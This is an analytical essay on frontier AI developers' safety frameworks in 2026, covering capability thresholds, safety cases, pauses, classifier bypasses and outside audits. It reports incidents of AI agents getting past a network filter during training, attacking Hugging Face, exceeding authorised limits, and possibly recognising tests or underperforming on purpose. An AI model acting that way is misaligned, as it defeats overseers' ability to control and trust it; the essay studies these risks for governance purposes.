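Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although METR lists cyber operations among the dangers that the policy's 2025 version covered. Its most ambitious threshold is for automated research. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the speed of AI progress. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, together equivalent to nine times as much computing power. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Anthropic revised this definition in both April and July 2026,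 and admits that it has been hard to make measurable.

These promises differ in legal force. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose, and OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for practices that exceed current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise calls its policy voluntary and handles legal duties in separate documents. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a company's most demanding promises.

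### One model, two releases

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted organisations and Claude Fable 5, with extra classifiers, for the public. For biology and chemistry, this split follows from the threshold for known weapons, where ASL-3 requires classifiers but lets trusted users apply for exemptions. To cross the higher threshold, for new weapons, a model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed this threshold, although its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

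Anthropic had revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release. The 2025 version covered any model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, and the new model might well have qualified. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the real danger better, which is plausible, but it made the change shortly before judging the model against the threshold.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic imposed its restrictions on hacking on its own judgment. This shows that a developer can go beyond its framework, but Anthropic could also have released the model without these restrictions and still complied with the policy.

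The safety of the public release depended on its classifiers, since anyone who got past them reached the same model that the vetted group used. A bypass in June led to the withdrawal of both models within days. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds ways past its classifiers at least as well as all its paid outside testers combined. That comparison covered biological weapons, whereas the June bypass had exposed software vulnerabilities.

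### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a threshold driving a decision. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

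The release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full abilities only to a small group of testers. Anthropic had split access in a similar way, but OpenAI could cite a published threshold.

The margin worked as intended, because OpenAI strengthened its controls in August without waiting for confirmation. But the Critical level requires safeguards during development. OpenAI had already developed much of the model by the time the test results gave cause for concern. To meet that requirement from the start, a developer has to predict a dangerous ability before training creates it.

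### Pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as the two reasons for slowing down. Only the evidence about Astra involved a capability threshold. The company had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring will also keep using about 20 percent extra computing. At that rate, chips that could have supported 60 training runs would support 50.

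According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI responded to something agents had done, regardless of their rating for dangerous abilities.

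Behaviour also explains why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model held back to meet safety standards. A model can fail a behavioural test like this without being more capable than its predecessor, so a framework built around capability thresholds can't easily account for this kind of failure.

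OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access. It regularly tests its training system by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, which makes sense because the framework doesn't explain many of its recent decisions.

Anthropic also announced a delay in November. It pushed the start of training for its next model back at least six weeks, to January, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as proactive and said no incident had prompted it. In the same month, Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial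 Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### How a safety case works

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases, or evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting, in 1965. Operators of offshore oil and gas installations have had to produce them under regulations from 1992. A simple case for releasing a model might have these parts:

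| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing this model won't significantly help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Setting | The developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps the classifiers on |
| Argument | The model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, and the classifiers block most requests for the rest |
| Evidence | Scores on biology tests; results of attempts to get past the classifiers |
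| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model; the testers were as skilled as real attackers |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose testers spent 1,000 hours trying to get past the classifiers and failed. Their failure supports the claim only if real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example for going directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

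Their own example starts from the goal that a frontier system causes no catastrophe, and divides that goal between two hazards, the system helping with weapons and the system pretending to be aligned. For each hazard, the developer lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each. To keep the system from helping with weapons, for instance, the developer might filter the training data, add classifiers and monitor how people use the model.

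Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models secretly pursue harmful aims through eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to Anthropic. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" meant 2 percent and "somewhat likely" meant 60 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards wouldn't stop it would be 0.8 percent (0.02 × 0.4). Readers who attach other numbers to those words will get quite different results.

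Anthropic bases these claims partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its assessment of the current ones. Both could be wrong if models can recognise tests and behave well during them, a possibility the company lists among the limitations of its analysis. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

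### When to write the case

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases for frontier AI, which developers tend to write once a model is finished, to justify releasing it. In aviation, an engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. A developer that tests a finished model and finds no problem has a much weaker case, especially since the tests may have missed something. Feakins and colleagues call the worst outcome "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made.

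They would keep the method but start the case before training and update it until the developer retires the model. Early drafts could then influence choices such as which texts to train on, or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning is harder to read.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. It has introduced safety cases, demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. During research, it relies more on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model's alignment. These changes partly answer the criticism, but Feakins and colleagues also warn against making a separate safety case for each stage, since a choice made in training can create a danger that appears only in use.

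OpenAI wants other developers to accept a similar rule. According to RBC-Ukraine, it has proposed that every leading developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially. To cross the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough.

The proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If a model assigns probability p_i to each of the N words or word pieces that actually come next, its perplexity is

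exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i).

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is easy to calculate during training, but on its own it is a poor guide to danger. Giving a model new tools can make it much better at hacking without changing its perplexity. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and accepts that no measure of intelligence guarantees control.

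### Developers as their own judges

Under all three frameworks, the company that profits from a release also decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, welcomes some of the changes but finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, criticized OpenAI for leaving it very unclear how much assurance its safeguards against misuse had to provide.

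In established risk management, a company sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging AI practices may undermine such methods. Anthropic's repeated revisions may be an example. The company could reply that it publishes every change, and that keeping a badly worded threshold would lead to bad decisions. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision fixes a mistake or just suits the company.

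Developers know their models best. Anthropic also has some checks on its decisions. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the same risk anyway. These checks make it harder to hide a bad decision, but everyone with the power to overrule one belongs to the company or its governing bodies.

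### Missed abilities and late safeguards

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking several answers and keeping the best. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually see it fail, but an attacker who tries 20 times and can recognise success has an 88 percent chance of getting a solution (1 − 0.9^20). Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had substantially understated the models' abilities. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do.

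Better testing technique helps less if a model deliberately underperforms, or if nobody can say what score would be dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore wrote the report on sabotage risk that it would have had to write if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response when tests can't settle the question, because the safeguard no longer depends on the answer.

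Thresholds may also lead developers to add safeguards too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anybody had rated Astra as Critical and while the safeguards meant for customers were switched off. Google DeepMind (2025) partly addresses this problem by applying some measures before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. Earlier safeguards slow work on models that turn out to be harmless, but the delay is easier to justify for agents that can act on the internet than for models that only answer questions.

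The 2025 commentary on OpenAI's framework defends waiting when a developer can still withdraw its model, because small-scale misuse will probably come before large-scale misuse. This argument is reasonable for scams and routine hacking but weaker for pathogens.

### Promises under competition

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), the company could deploy a model that crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to pause.

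Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful ones would then set the pace. Suppose a rival's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has a 0.5 percent chance. If the risks are independent and both companies go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995, or about 2.5 percent. If only Anthropic pauses, it is 2 percent. Pausing is therefore safer in this example unless Anthropic's presence lowers the rival's risk to about 1.5 percent or less. Anthropic hopes to make its rivals safer through research, example and advocacy, but nobody has measured this effect.

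Anthropic's policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models capable enough to automate AI research. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead but can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the other, all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. The policy doesn't require a delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Such a race may also be the most likely situation, since Amodei observes that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

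The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees the change mainly as a loss of trust, and reports that many people now expect Anthropic to do little that would interfere with its business plans. The delay announced in November counts against that prediction, because six weeks is a substantial part of a few months' lead. Anthropic also remains free under the policy to pause in any situation, and says it would strongly consider doing so. But competitors can't rely on a pause that Anthropic would only consider, and the original promise was partly meant to give others a reason to make a similar one.

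### Outside evaluators and required audits

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed this arrangement in September 2026, and Perez recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. Such an evaluator could have seen the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

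An auditor instead checks a company's conduct against a set of rules. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. A separate outside review examines the reasoning in a risk report. It is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

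Independent review is also hard to arrange. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and those whose income depends entirely on it and similar firms. It calls its outside reviews an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them. An independent reviewer can still overlook the same risks as a developer, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it gave agents too much freedom in its own tests.

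Outsiders who find a problem need someone with the power to act on it. An American executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models but does not create a mandatory approval system. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but it did so under protest and through voluntary agreements. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

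In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. He wants a law under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. This would address the weakness the frameworks share, because someone other than the developer would make the final decision.

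Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, doubts that Anthropic's lobbying matches these aims. According to thezvi, he objects that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override important parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting California's law and delaying Mythos. These are relevant to the company's motives, but they don't settle how much evidence a regulator should need to stop a release.
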